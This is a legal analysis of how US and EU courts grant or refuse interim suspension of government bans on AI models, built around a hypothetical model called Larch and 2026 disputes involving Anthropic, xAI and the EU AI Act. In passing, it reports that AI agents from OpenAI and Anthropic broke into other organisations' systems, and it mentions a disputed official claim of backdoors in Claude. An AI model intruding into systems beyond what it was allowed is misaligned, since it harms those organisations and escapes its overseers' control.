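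The regulator could reply that the company can switch Larch back on if it wins. Roberts reasoned similarly in *Nken*, holding that deportation is a serious burden but not automatically an irreparable harm, because people can continue their appeals from abroad and return if they win. The analogy is weaker if Larch will be obsolete by the time the appeal ends.

The developer also has to request a stay quickly. In a 2026 Fourth Circuit case, the government sought a stay of an injunction that had been in force for more than a year. Judge DeAndrea Gist Benjamin wrote in a concurring opinion that this unexplained delay ruled out any finding of irreparable harm. If Larch's developer waited until June to request a stay, the regulator would ask why the harm had been tolerable since March.

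### Customers, the public and secret evidence

Suppose a hospital uses Larch to read medical scans. The hospital's losses from the ban do not count as irreparable harm to the developer, but the judge does consider them when weighing harm to other people and the public interest. The developer would therefore file sworn statements from customers describing what they had lost and whether another model could replace Larch.

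When the government opposes a stay, courts treat harm to the opposing party and the public interest as a single question, because the government is supposed to represent the public. Judges must still consider how a stay could both help and harm the public. In *Forcht Bank*, suspending the rule might have delayed consumers' control over their financial data, while enforcing it might have exposed that data to thieves. The judge decided that these considerations favoured neither side. With Larch, a judge would have to weigh the interests of the hospital's patients against those of the possible victims of an attack that the model made easier.

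Roberts also warned in *Nken* against assuming that the government loses nothing when a court suspends one deportation. He added that the public interest in prompt removal may be greater if the person is particularly dangerous. By the same logic, evidence that Larch is dangerous would weigh against a stay even if the judge had doubts about the ban's legality. The evidence would also support the ban's legality.

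If both sides would suffer serious harm, the court may rule for the side likely to win the appeal until the appeal is decided. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), several states and companies asked the Supreme Court to suspend a federal air-pollution plan. Justice Neil Gorsuch found that both sides had strong arguments about harm and the public interest (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy). The Court suspended the plan because the EPA had probably not explained it adequately.

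A remark in *Winter* could help a regulator. The Supreme Court thought it relevant that the Navy was not starting "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects". The Navy had trained in the same waters for forty years and reported no documented sonar injury to a marine mammal there. A newly released model has no comparable record. But the remark concerned an environmental law that requires agencies to study the effects of their projects, so it is not a general rule that courts should stop new technologies.

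Judges are especially cautious about national security. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court accepted sworn statements from senior naval officers that realistic sonar training was vital, though it added that military interests do not always prevail. The developer's lawyers could read and answer statements like these, but they would have much more difficulty if officials told the judge that a classified test showed Larch breaking into military networks. A judge can read classified evidence in private, but the developer then cannot point out a flaw in the test.

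In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court gave a company partial protection against this problem. The president had ordered the Chinese-owned company to sell its wind-farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. The court held that the company should have received the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to respond, but that it had no right to see the classified evidence. An unclassified summary of the test might be enough for Larch's developer to show that the model had run without its usual safeguards, or that a rival's model could do the same thing.

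### Temporary orders that last

Judges can grant an administrative stay before applying the four factors. In *United States v. Texas*, Justice Barrett warned that a court could use one to avoid the *Nken* test for too long. She thought an administrative stay should last only until the judges can make an intelligent decision on the stay pending appeal. But she was reluctant for the Supreme Court to review administrative stays routinely, so the losing side may have no quick remedy if an appeals court is slow.

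An opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Kingdom v. Trump* (2026) criticised what it called an "administrative injunction" against the government. The district judge appeared to have issued it to gain time to rule on a pending motion, citing judicial economy and the interest of justice without applying the usual factors. The regulator could raise the same objection if a judge let Larch back online simply to have time to read the papers.

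Even the formal decision on a stay can take months. The Supreme Court heard argument on the government's request in *Trump v. Cook* on 21 January 2026 and ruled 159 days later, on 29 June. Cook kept her job throughout because a lower court's injunction remained in force. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Cooked Trump's Efforts to Remove Fed Board Member Lisa Cook* quotes the dissent of Justice Samuel Alito, who thought the court should have disposed of the request in a brief order the previous autumn. If a ruling on Larch took as long after argument, the first judge's temporary order would be in force for more than half of a nine-month appeal.

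### When the government asks for the stay

If the developer won in the lower courts, the regulator would have to satisfy the same factors to restore its ban. To get a stay from the Supreme Court, an applicant must also show that the justices would probably agree to review a decision against it. One 2026 ruling made the government's side of this test easier to satisfy, but no ruling that year replaced the test.

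In March 2026, President Donald Trump ordered officials to compile lists of citizens for the states, prioritise certain election prosecutions and begin drafting new rules for mail ballots. A district judge found the order unlawful and blocked it in 23 states and the District of Columbia for that year's elections. On 24 August, the Supreme Court suspended the judge's injunction in *Trump v. California* (2026) without deciding whether the order was lawful. The majority held that the states probably could not sue yet, because the order instructed only federal officials, and that the injunction irreparably harmed the government by interfering with the executive branch's internal work.

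Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that an injunction cannot harm the government by stopping it from doing something unlawful, and that the government had not defended the order's legality before the Supreme Court. The majority relied on *Trump v. CASA* (2025), which held that a court's error on a preliminary question can itself cause irreparable harm. Commentary on SCOTUSblog argues that *CASA* gave the government a much more lenient test than other litigants face.

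Larch's developer would be in a stronger position than the states, since the ban orders it to do something. But the regulator might have other preliminary arguments. For example, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts officials' actions under it from the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that contains section 705, so a regulator that had used export controls against Larch could argue that the judge had no power to suspend the ban under that section. After *Trump v. California*, it might get the ban restored on this ground without defending its evidence about the model.

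### Who benefits from a stay

*CASA* also limited whom an injunction can protect. Several judges had blocked an executive order on birthright citizenship nationwide. The Supreme Court held that such universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress gave federal courts in 1789, as Notice & Comment's *What Trump v. CASA Means for the Future of Universal Relief* explains. A judge should give the plaintiffs complete relief, but extend an injunction to other people only when that relief requires it.

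This limit matters little if the regulator bans one model and its developer sues, because the developer can serve all its customers again once the judge suspends the order. But if only the hospital sued, an injunction might let the developer supply Larch only to that hospital. If the regulator had banned every model above a certain level of ability, an injunction for Larch's developer could put Larch back on the market while models from rivals that had not sued stayed banned.

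Section 705 may allow broader relief, because it lets a court postpone the agency's action itself. *CASA* did not decide what the Administrative Procedure Act permits. *In CASA You Missed It* (Sohoni, 2026) argues that the ruling left remedies under the act intact and that the Trump administration has consistently exaggerated its reach. Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* (2026) reports a decision that took the same view. The judge in *Forcht Bank* agreed and relied on section 705 to put the whole data-sharing rule on hold, although he worded his final order as an injunction against enforcing it.

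In the dispute over company ownership, the government asked the second Texas judge to limit his section 705 stay to the people who had sued. It could also point out that the section permits relief only as far as necessary to prevent irreparable injury. Courts have not settled how broad these stays should be. Dlugoleski (2026) notes that courts in several circuits have favoured universal relief under the act, but that at least one court in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, used *CASA*'s complete-relief principle as guidance for a section 705 stay. Many AI developers are based in California, so the disagreement could affect them directly.

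Developers could partly avoid the problem by suing together. The plaintiffs in *Forcht Bank*, who included an association of about 150 Kentucky banks, argued that even after *CASA* an injunction could cover the members of an association that sued. A trade association of AI companies could seek the same protection for its members. Sohoni writes that class actions also remain available.

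## Interim rulings in US cases about AI

American judges ruled on several requests for interim relief from AI companies in 2026. The best-documented case is Anthropic's dispute with the US military, in which two courts reached opposite results on similar facts within two weeks of each other. Two suits by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged state laws. The judges faced unrecoverable losses, disputed claims of danger and very little time, as in Larch's case, but unlike in that case, no regulator had banned a model from the market.

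### Anthropic's exclusion from government supply

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of the models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

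On 4 March, Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth that relied on different statutes. One cited section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems. The other cited the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 act, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in that court and one in a San Francisco district court.

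| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Measures challenged | Both announcements of 27 February and the section 3252 designation | The designation under the 2018 act |
| Interim ruling | Injunction on 26 March, in effect from 2 April | Stay refused on 8 April, but case expedited |
| Final ruling | Mostly for Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September |

These measures excluded Anthropic from government supply, but Claude stayed on sale to the public. The June directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 was a separate matter. Both sides agreed that the department could stop buying Claude. They disagreed about whether it could also stop its contractors from using Claude, and whether the president could order every other agency to stop dealing with the company.

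### The injunction in San Francisco

Judge Rita Lin ruled 17 days after Anthropic sued. The company had also asked for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days, but she wanted a fuller record and time for the government to respond. In its response, the government disclosed for the first time the memo that explained the designation, in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned of hidden "backdoors" in Claude. Anthropic replied with a sworn statement that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the military's systems. Michael filed a further declaration but did not dispute this.

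Lin found that the financial and reputational damage could cripple Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled within days, and some customers had cancelled contracts. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with concerns, and one partner had moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model.

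She also found that Anthropic would probably win, mainly because officials appeared to be punishing it for criticising them in public. The national-security argument didn't persuade her, because the measures went much further than the stated concern required. If the department feared losing control of its operations, it could stop using Claude.

The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked all three measures and used section 705 to postpone the effective date of Hegseth's two. It did not require the department to use Claude, so Lin saw no evidence that the injunction would cost the government anything. Lin set Anthropic's bond at $100, as security for the government's losses if the injunction proved wrong.

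She delayed the injunction for seven days so that the government could ask the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above her, for an emergency stay. Anthropic did not object. The government appealed but never asked for the stay, and the injunction took effect on 2 April, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Later that month the Ninth Circuit put the appeal on hold. MLex, a legal news service, quotes the government's argument that the Washington case might narrow the issues or make the appeal unnecessary. The government may have felt little urgency because the other designation still let the department exclude Anthropic. But waiting weakened its later claims about the injunction's harm.

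### The refusal in Washington

On 11 March, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to stay the second designation. Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three judges refused without deciding who was likely to win. They called the legal questions novel and difficult, and found that the balance of harms favoured the government in any case. In *Winter*, the Navy sonar case, the Supreme Court had likewise ruled without deciding who was likely to win.

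The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, since it could not recover lost revenue, but they considered the harm mainly financial. Anthropic said officials were retaliating against its speech, but it had not shown that it was speaking any less during the lawsuit. The judges also cited statements by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, against it. He had said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and had told employees that the public saw the company as heroes. If Larch's developer reassured its customers and investors after a ban, the regulator could cite those statements against it too.

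The judges weighed this harm against the burden on the military during an active conflict. They thought a stay would force the department to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor" of critical technology. They noted that the department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, and that the two had recently disagreed about which military uses their existing terms allowed.

The two courts were partly answering different questions. Lin reviewed an order to the whole federal government and a command that contractors stop working with Anthropic entirely. The D.C. Circuit considered only the department's own supply chain and noted that contractors could still use Claude for other customers. Jones Walker adds that courts apply the test for a stay of a final agency decision more strictly than the similar test for an injunction.

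The courts also differed on how closely to examine a security claim before relying on it. Lin asked how Anthropic could sabotage a model it could not reach. The D.C. Circuit told both sides to address in their briefs whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, and deferred to the department in the meantime.

Larch's developer could argue that the D.C. Circuit's main reason does not apply to a general ban, since letting other people use Larch would not force the government to buy anything. The regulator could reply that courts should defer just as much here to officials' judgments about national security, and that a dangerous model on the open market threatens many more people than a disputed contract does.

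The D.C. Circuit agreed to hear the case quickly. Both sides filed their main briefs within five weeks, and the judges heard argument on 19 May. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the judges asked for more briefs two days later. In June they combined the case with a second petition from Anthropic and, over Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's objection, ordered another round of briefing that lasted until August. They ruled 200 days after Anthropic first filed, so the expedited schedule led to an early hearing but not an early ruling. Lin reached a final judgment in 171 days, although hers was a trial court decision that the government could still appeal. If Larch's developer sued on 3 March and also waited 200 days, it would have its ruling in mid-September.

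### What the final rulings add

By August, the government had abandoned much of its original security case. On 17 March, Michael had told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk that a future update might contain something harmful. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government eventually conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

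Lin held that the section 3252 designation was unlawful and that officials had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and fair procedure. She thought the company could easily have corrected the department's misunderstanding if officials had raised their concerns first. She also saw little urgency in the officials' behavior. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, and by April the government was discussing work with the company on Anthropic's new Mythos model.

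Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed a brief supporting the government in Washington. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of a critical tool. That is a reasonable argument for choosing another vendor, which Lin's order allowed, but a weaker one for telling every federal agency to stop using Claude.

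On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. It also found that the department had acted because of a contract term, not because Anthropic supported AI regulation, and had given the company prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

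The majority and the dissent disagreed about whether a supplier must intend harm to be a supply-chain risk. The 2018 act lists sabotage and malicious changes to a system, but also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" it. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, reports that the majority read "manipulate" to include any skilful control, whatever the motive. Henderson dissented, writing that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce usage limits that the department considers unreasonable.

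The two final rulings are compatible as readings of the statutes, because section 3252 defines the risk as something an "adversary" may do. They are much harder to reconcile on the Constitution, because Lin found retaliation and no meaningful notice where the D.C. Circuit, looking at the same events, found a contract dispute and a fair process.

They also differ on how much the unpredictability of AI matters. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that during the May argument, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. Every large language model is unpredictable in this way. If that were enough to justify action against one developer, a regulator could act against any of them, and a court would learn nothing about whether Larch was more dangerous than its competitors.

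### How well the interim rulings held up

Each court's final ruling agreed with its interim one. This is only weak evidence that courts can predict the outcome of a case from a few weeks of argument, because the same judges decided both stages. Lin was ruling on her own prediction, and the D.C. Circuit had not made one. A judge can think that an order should stay in force during an appeal and later vote to overturn it. Henderson recorded no dissent when the court refused the stay in April, but in September she concluded that the designation was unlawful.

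On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. If Anthropic eventually wins, an unlawful exclusion will have been in force since the spring because Anthropic was denied a stay.

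In August, the government asked Lin to delay her final order by seven days, as she had in March. She refused, because officials had complied with the San Francisco injunction for more than five months without identifying any harm from it. Larch's developer could make the same argument if a court let the model run from March to December and nothing went wrong. But the department never had to use Claude during those five months, so the lack of harm was little evidence that military use was safe. Nine months without incident would also be little evidence about the risk of a rare but catastrophic misuse of Larch.

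Interim relief can also make the harm it prevents harder to see. The government argued that Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring showed the designation had not hurt it. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company at the time. She relied instead on the losses from the first few weeks and on Anthropic's unrebutted estimate that it would lose billions of dollars in 2026 if the measures returned. A developer that wins a stay should therefore keep careful records of what happened before the stay took effect.

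In the August ruling, five agencies, including NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, defeated one of Anthropic's claims because the record did not show that their steps to stop using Claude were final decisions. The agencies still lost on the constitutional claims. Outside such claims, developers can find a temporary pause harder to challenge than a formal ban, even if customers lose access on the same day.

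Winning a final judgment may not lift an order either. Nine days before Lin ruled, the D.C. Circuit had found that the government denied fair procedure to Hesai, which it had labelled a Chinese military company. The court sent the decision back to officials but left the label in place. Lin refused to take the same approach for Anthropic because the government's errors went beyond procedure. If Larch's developer won only because the regulator had failed to give it notice, the ban might remain in force while the regulator repeated the process.

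### xAI and Minnesota's "nudification" law

Minnesota banned AI "nudification", the use of software to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. xAI challenged the ban in federal court. The company reportedly sued three days before the law took effect and failed to get interim relief because it had waited too long and offered weak evidence of harm. It failed again on 9 September. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, granted interim relief in one sentence without giving reasons. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reported that the law was on hold.

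xAI was challenging a Minnesota statute rather than a regulator's order. It could not ask an agency to suspend its own decision, and section 705 covers only federal agencies, so it needed an injunction to stop Minnesota from enforcing the law. There was also no agency file like the Michael memo for a judge to examine for weak reasoning.

A statute also usually gives companies more warning. A company that sues in the last week before the statute takes effect has to explain why it waited, and leaves the judge almost no time to decide. Larch's developer would have no warning if the regulator's order took effect on the day it was issued. Anthropic sued six days after Hegseth signed the designations, so nobody could plausibly accuse it of delay. Suing early over a statute also has risks, because a judge may decide that the harm is still speculative, or the state may amend the law before it applies.

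Anthropic could point to cancelled contracts and stalled deals as evidence of harm, but a company that sues before a law takes effect usually has to rely on predictions. It also has to explain why it cannot avoid most of the harm by complying. If Minnesota's law only required the company to disable one feature, a judge would want to know how much that would cost. The people whose photographs others might misuse have a strong competing interest, because a later ruling cannot reliably remove images that have already spread.

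The Eighth Circuit gave no reasons for its order, which makes it difficult to learn from. The judges may have thought that the law probably violated the First Amendment, or that the lower court had underestimated xAI's losses. They may simply have wanted to prevent enforcement while they considered the case. Minnesota's legislators would respond differently to each reason. A short order can be sensible when judges have had little time and don't want to commit themselves on the merits. But the D.C. Circuit explained its refusal in four pages while leaving the merits open, and it gave both sides questions to address in their next arguments.

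Since *CASA*, an injunction normally covers only those who sued. Even if a law is reported to be "on hold", the state may still be able to enforce it against other companies with similar products.

### Colorado's agreed standstill

xAI got a similar pause in Colorado without having to prove anything. The state's AI Act, which includes rules against algorithmic discrimination, was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. xAI sued on 9 April, more than eleven weeks earlier. It argued that the law would force developers to change their models' outputs to match the state's preferred views. The US Department of Justice joined the case two weeks later, the first time it had tried to invalidate a state AI law under an executive order of December 2025.

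xAI and Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, then jointly asked the court to suspend enforcement. A magistrate judge agreed on 27 April, according to the National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). Weiser promised not to write rules under the act or enforce it until the legislative session had ended and any resulting rulemaking was complete. xAI did not have to request an injunction until 28 days after the state adopted final rules or a replacement law. The pause therefore had no fixed end date.

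Both sides had good reasons to agree. In March, a working group the governor set up had proposed a much narrower law that would start in January 2027, so without an agreement the two sides might have spent months arguing about provisions the legislature was about to replace. Companies also learned well before 30 June that they would not face immediate enforcement. But the people the act was meant to protect from discrimination had no part in the agreement, and no judge had to weigh their interests against xAI's.

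Officials give up little by making such an agreement if they do not expect serious harm in the meantime. Larch's regulator would be unlikely to accept one if it believed that the model could break into hospital networks. But the government can also refuse to agree when it has little left to defend. In March, its lawyer told Lin that Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all". The department still would not agree to an order blocking the ban, so Anthropic needed an injunction.

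## Interim relief in the EU and its member states

The EU AI Act lets officials order an AI product off the market. It separates general-purpose models, such as Larch, from AI systems, the finished products that run on them, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications. The European Commission polices the models, and national authorities police many of the systems. Which authority issued a ban determines which court a company can ask to suspend it and which test applies.

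### Who can block what under the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the procedure for AI systems. It starts when a country's market-surveillance authority, which checks products on sale, suspects that a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. If the authority finds that the system breaks the AI Act, it tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does not do enough, the authority must take provisional measures, which can include banning the system in that country.

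The measures are provisional in that other member states and the Commission can object to them within three months, or within 30 days if the system breaks one of the act's outright prohibitions. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified and authorities in other member states must restrict the system too. If someone objects, the Commission reviews the ban, and the country must lift it if the Commission finds it unjustified, according to the European Commission's *Article 81*. A company can therefore escape a national ban without going to court, but the ban stays in force in the meantime.

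In July 2026 the EU moved authority over many AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Under the amended text in the Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office has exclusive power over most systems that a company builds on its own model. The exceptions include critical infrastructure and products already covered by EU safety law. The AI Office would deal with a chatbot from Larch's developer, while a national authority would deal with a recruitment tool that another company had built on Larch. A national authority worried about the chatbot can ask the AI Office to act, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will. The detailed procedure for such cases was still a draft in November, when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) proposed changes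 to it.

The European Commission's *Article 93* gives the Commission power over the models themselves. The Commission can "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also hold a structured dialogue first and make the provider's promises binding instead of banning the model.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the power to "request" as a power to require. A provider that refuses risks a fine, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, puts at up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU courts can suspend only acts with binding legal effects. The threat of a fine probably gives a request such effects, though the Commission might argue that the provider should wait for a fine and challenge that instead.

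The Commission can also act before it has finished investigating. Under Article 5(3) of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, it can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the provider has broken the act, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the act protects.

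CCIA Europe, a technology trade group, objected to this power while it was still a draft. Its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) argued that the AI Act allows such measures only against systems, and that the draft gave providers no right to a hearing. The Commission kept the power without adding a right to a hearing. The objection about hearings is the weaker one, because a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. That law guarantees a hearing but lets authorities postpone it in an emergency.

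The first complaint could cause the Commission more trouble. The regulation cites the AI Act's provisions on evaluating models and imposing fines as its legal basis, and neither mentions bans. If the Commission used Article 5(3) against Larch, the developer could ask the EU courts to disregard that article as beyond the Commission's powers. This would be a serious legal argument, and it would not depend on whether Larch was safe.

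### When the powers apply, and their use so far

Articles 79 and 93 have applied since 2 August 2026, but many of the duties officials would use them to enforce start later. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment start on 2 December 2027, and those for safety components in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. A national authority that wanted to ban the recruitment tool today would need another ground, such as a prohibited practice or a breach of the transparency rules. Since 2 December 2026, the prohibited practices have included generating sexually explicit images of people without their consent, similar to the "nudification"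 that Minnesota banned.

The Commission has so far mostly requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and Cornelißen counts more than 30 recipients. According to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers model testing. Neither the requests nor Regnier's statement took a model off the market, so there was no ban for the EU courts to suspend.

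National enforcement started more slowly. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had named a single contact point to the Commission, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### Asking the EU courts to suspend a Commission decision

If the Commission banned Larch, the developer would have about two months to sue in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the ban would stay in force unless the court suspended it. Article 279 lets the court order other interim measures, which could include letting existing customers keep access.

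The developer must file its main case before it can ask for interim relief. The president of the General Court usually decides alone, and can briefly suspend the ban before the Commission has replied, much as an American court can with an administrative stay. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice.

The applicant must show that it has a serious case on the merits and that the matter is urgent, and the balance of interests must favour the applicant. The application fails if any of these conditions is not met. EU judges don't let a very strong legal argument make up for a lack of urgency, except in a narrow group of disputes over public contracts.

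The merits condition is easier to meet than its American equivalent, which under *Nken* requires a strong showing of likely success. In the EU, an applicant needs only one argument that appears, at first sight, to have reasonable substance, for instance because it raises a difficult legal question with no obvious answer. Larch's developer could probably meet that standard by disputing whether the research exemption applied or whether Article 5(3) was valid.

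Most applicants have more difficulty with urgency. They must show that they would probably suffer serious and irreparable damage before the final judgment, and EU judges normally treat financial loss as reparable because the company can later sue for damages. Larch's $90 million in lost revenue would therefore count for little. The Court of Justice held in *Commission v Euroalliages* (2001) that uncertainty about winning damages does not in itself make a loss irreparable. Larch therefore could not establish urgency just by arguing that its damages claim might fail, even though the EU institutions pay compensation only for a sufficiently serious breach of the law and a ban can be unlawful without meeting that standard.

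The rule is hard on companies because an EU judge can refuse them interim relief on the ground that they can sue for damages, even if the claim would probably fail. In *Forcht Bank*, by contrast, an American judge found the banks' costs irreparable because the banks had no way to recover them from the government.

Financial loss can count as urgent if it would put the company out of business before the judgment. In 2002 the General Court's president conditionally suspended an order requiring the German glassmaker Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau to repay state aid, because immediate repayment threatened its existence. The company lost its main case two years later. Judges assess the threat to survival across the whole corporate group, including what a parent company or major shareholder could contribute. A start-up whose only product was Larch might pass this test, but a subsidiary of a large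 technology company almost certainly would not.

A company can also argue that it would permanently lose its position in the market. It then has to show that a legal or structural obstacle, not just ordinary competition, would stop it from winning back a substantial share. If Larch's customers had rebuilt their products around a rival's model, the developer would need evidence that they could not practically switch back.

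As in the United States, the judge considers harm to customers such as the hospital only when balancing the interests, unless those customers bring their own case.

Even a company that proves irreparable harm can lose on that balance, as Amazon did in 2024. Amazon had challenged its designation as a very large platform under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and wanted to avoid publishing a database of the adverts it showed. The General Court's president suspended that duty in September 2023, but the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed him six months later. The vice-president accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm, but thought a suspension could delay achieving the law's aims by several years. The General Court rejected Amazon's main case in November 2025. The Commission could make the same argument about delay to oppose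 suspending a ban on Larch, and the argument would be stronger if the ban concerned physical danger.

### The antibiotic ban in Pfizer Animal Health

*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* is the closest EU precedent for a ban based on a danger that scientists dispute. Farmers used virginiamycin, an antibiotic made by Pfizer, to make animals grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to bacteria that infect people, making related human medicines useless. Denmark banned the product in January 1998. In July, the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that using virginiamycin to promote growth posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, still banned it and three other antibiotics as growth promoters across the EU in December.

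Pfizer sued and asked for a suspension. The president of the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) refused on 30 June 1999. He was not persuaded that Pfizer's mainly financial losses were irreparable, and in any case he put public health ahead of the company's economic interests. The president of the Court of Justice dismissed Pfizer's appeal that November.

The precautionary principle largely explains how the judge weighed the two sides. The principle lets EU institutions act against a serious risk before scientists have fully established it. In an interim hearing, unresolved scientific doubt therefore tends to count in favour of the ban. Wrongly keeping virginiamycin off the market would cost Pfizer sales, but if the judge wrongly allowed it back and resistance spread to people, no later judgment could reverse that. He could therefore favour the ban without deciding how likely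 the spread was.

The Court of Justice had similarly refused in July 1996 to suspend the EU's ban on British beef exports during the epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease. Scientists did not yet know how readily people could catch the human form of the disease. The court upheld the ban in 1998.

The court upheld the ban in its final ruling on Pfizer's case on 11 September 2002, more than three and a half years after the ban was imposed. The judges held that the Council did not have to wait until the risk was fully apparent, and could depart from its own scientific committee if it gave reasons with comparable scientific support. But the Council could not act on a purely hypothetical risk, and it needed as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed. The ruling is weak evidence that virginiamycin was dangerous, because the judges looked only for manifest errors in the Council's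 assessment. But it does show that the refusal of interim relief did not keep a lawful product off the market.

The same reasoning would help the Commission against Larch if officials had tested the model and found, for example, that it could plan attacks on hospital networks. It would help much less if they had only extrapolated from the computing power used to train it. The developer could also point out that the precautionary principle developed in environmental and health law, and that the courts have not clearly extended it to computer security. A hosted model also differs from an antibiotic in that the developer can switch Larch off as soon as evidence of misuse appears, whereas nobody can recall resistant bacteria. That difference would help the developer little if the first misuse could be catastrophic.

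Health concerns don't always prevail at the interim stage. Pfizer lost, but the makers of some slimming drugs obtained a suspension in *Artegodan* in 2000.

### Asking a national court to suspend a national order

If a national authority banned the recruitment tool built on Larch, the tool's maker would go to a court in that country. The AI Act has no common test for suspending such a ban, so national procedure applies, within limits the Court of Justice set in three cases.

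*Factortame* (1990) established that national courts must have the power to suspend national law that may breach European law. Largely Spanish-owned companies ran fishing boats registered in Britain, and a 1988 British statute imposed nationality and residence conditions that most of them could not meet. They argued that the statute broke European law. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, thought they might be ruined before the case ended, but English law did not allow an injunction against the government. The Court of Justice held that a national court must set aside a rule if it is the only obstacle to interim relief protecting European rights. The companies got their injunction, and in 1991 the Court of Justice ruled that the conditions were unlawful.

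In *Unibet* (2007), a betting company wanted to advertise in Sweden despite a national ban. The Court of Justice held that national courts apply their own criteria for interim relief, as long as they treat EU claims no worse than similar domestic ones and do not make relief practically impossible or excessively difficult to obtain. The maker of the recruitment tool could therefore win a suspension in one country and be refused one in another on the same facts.

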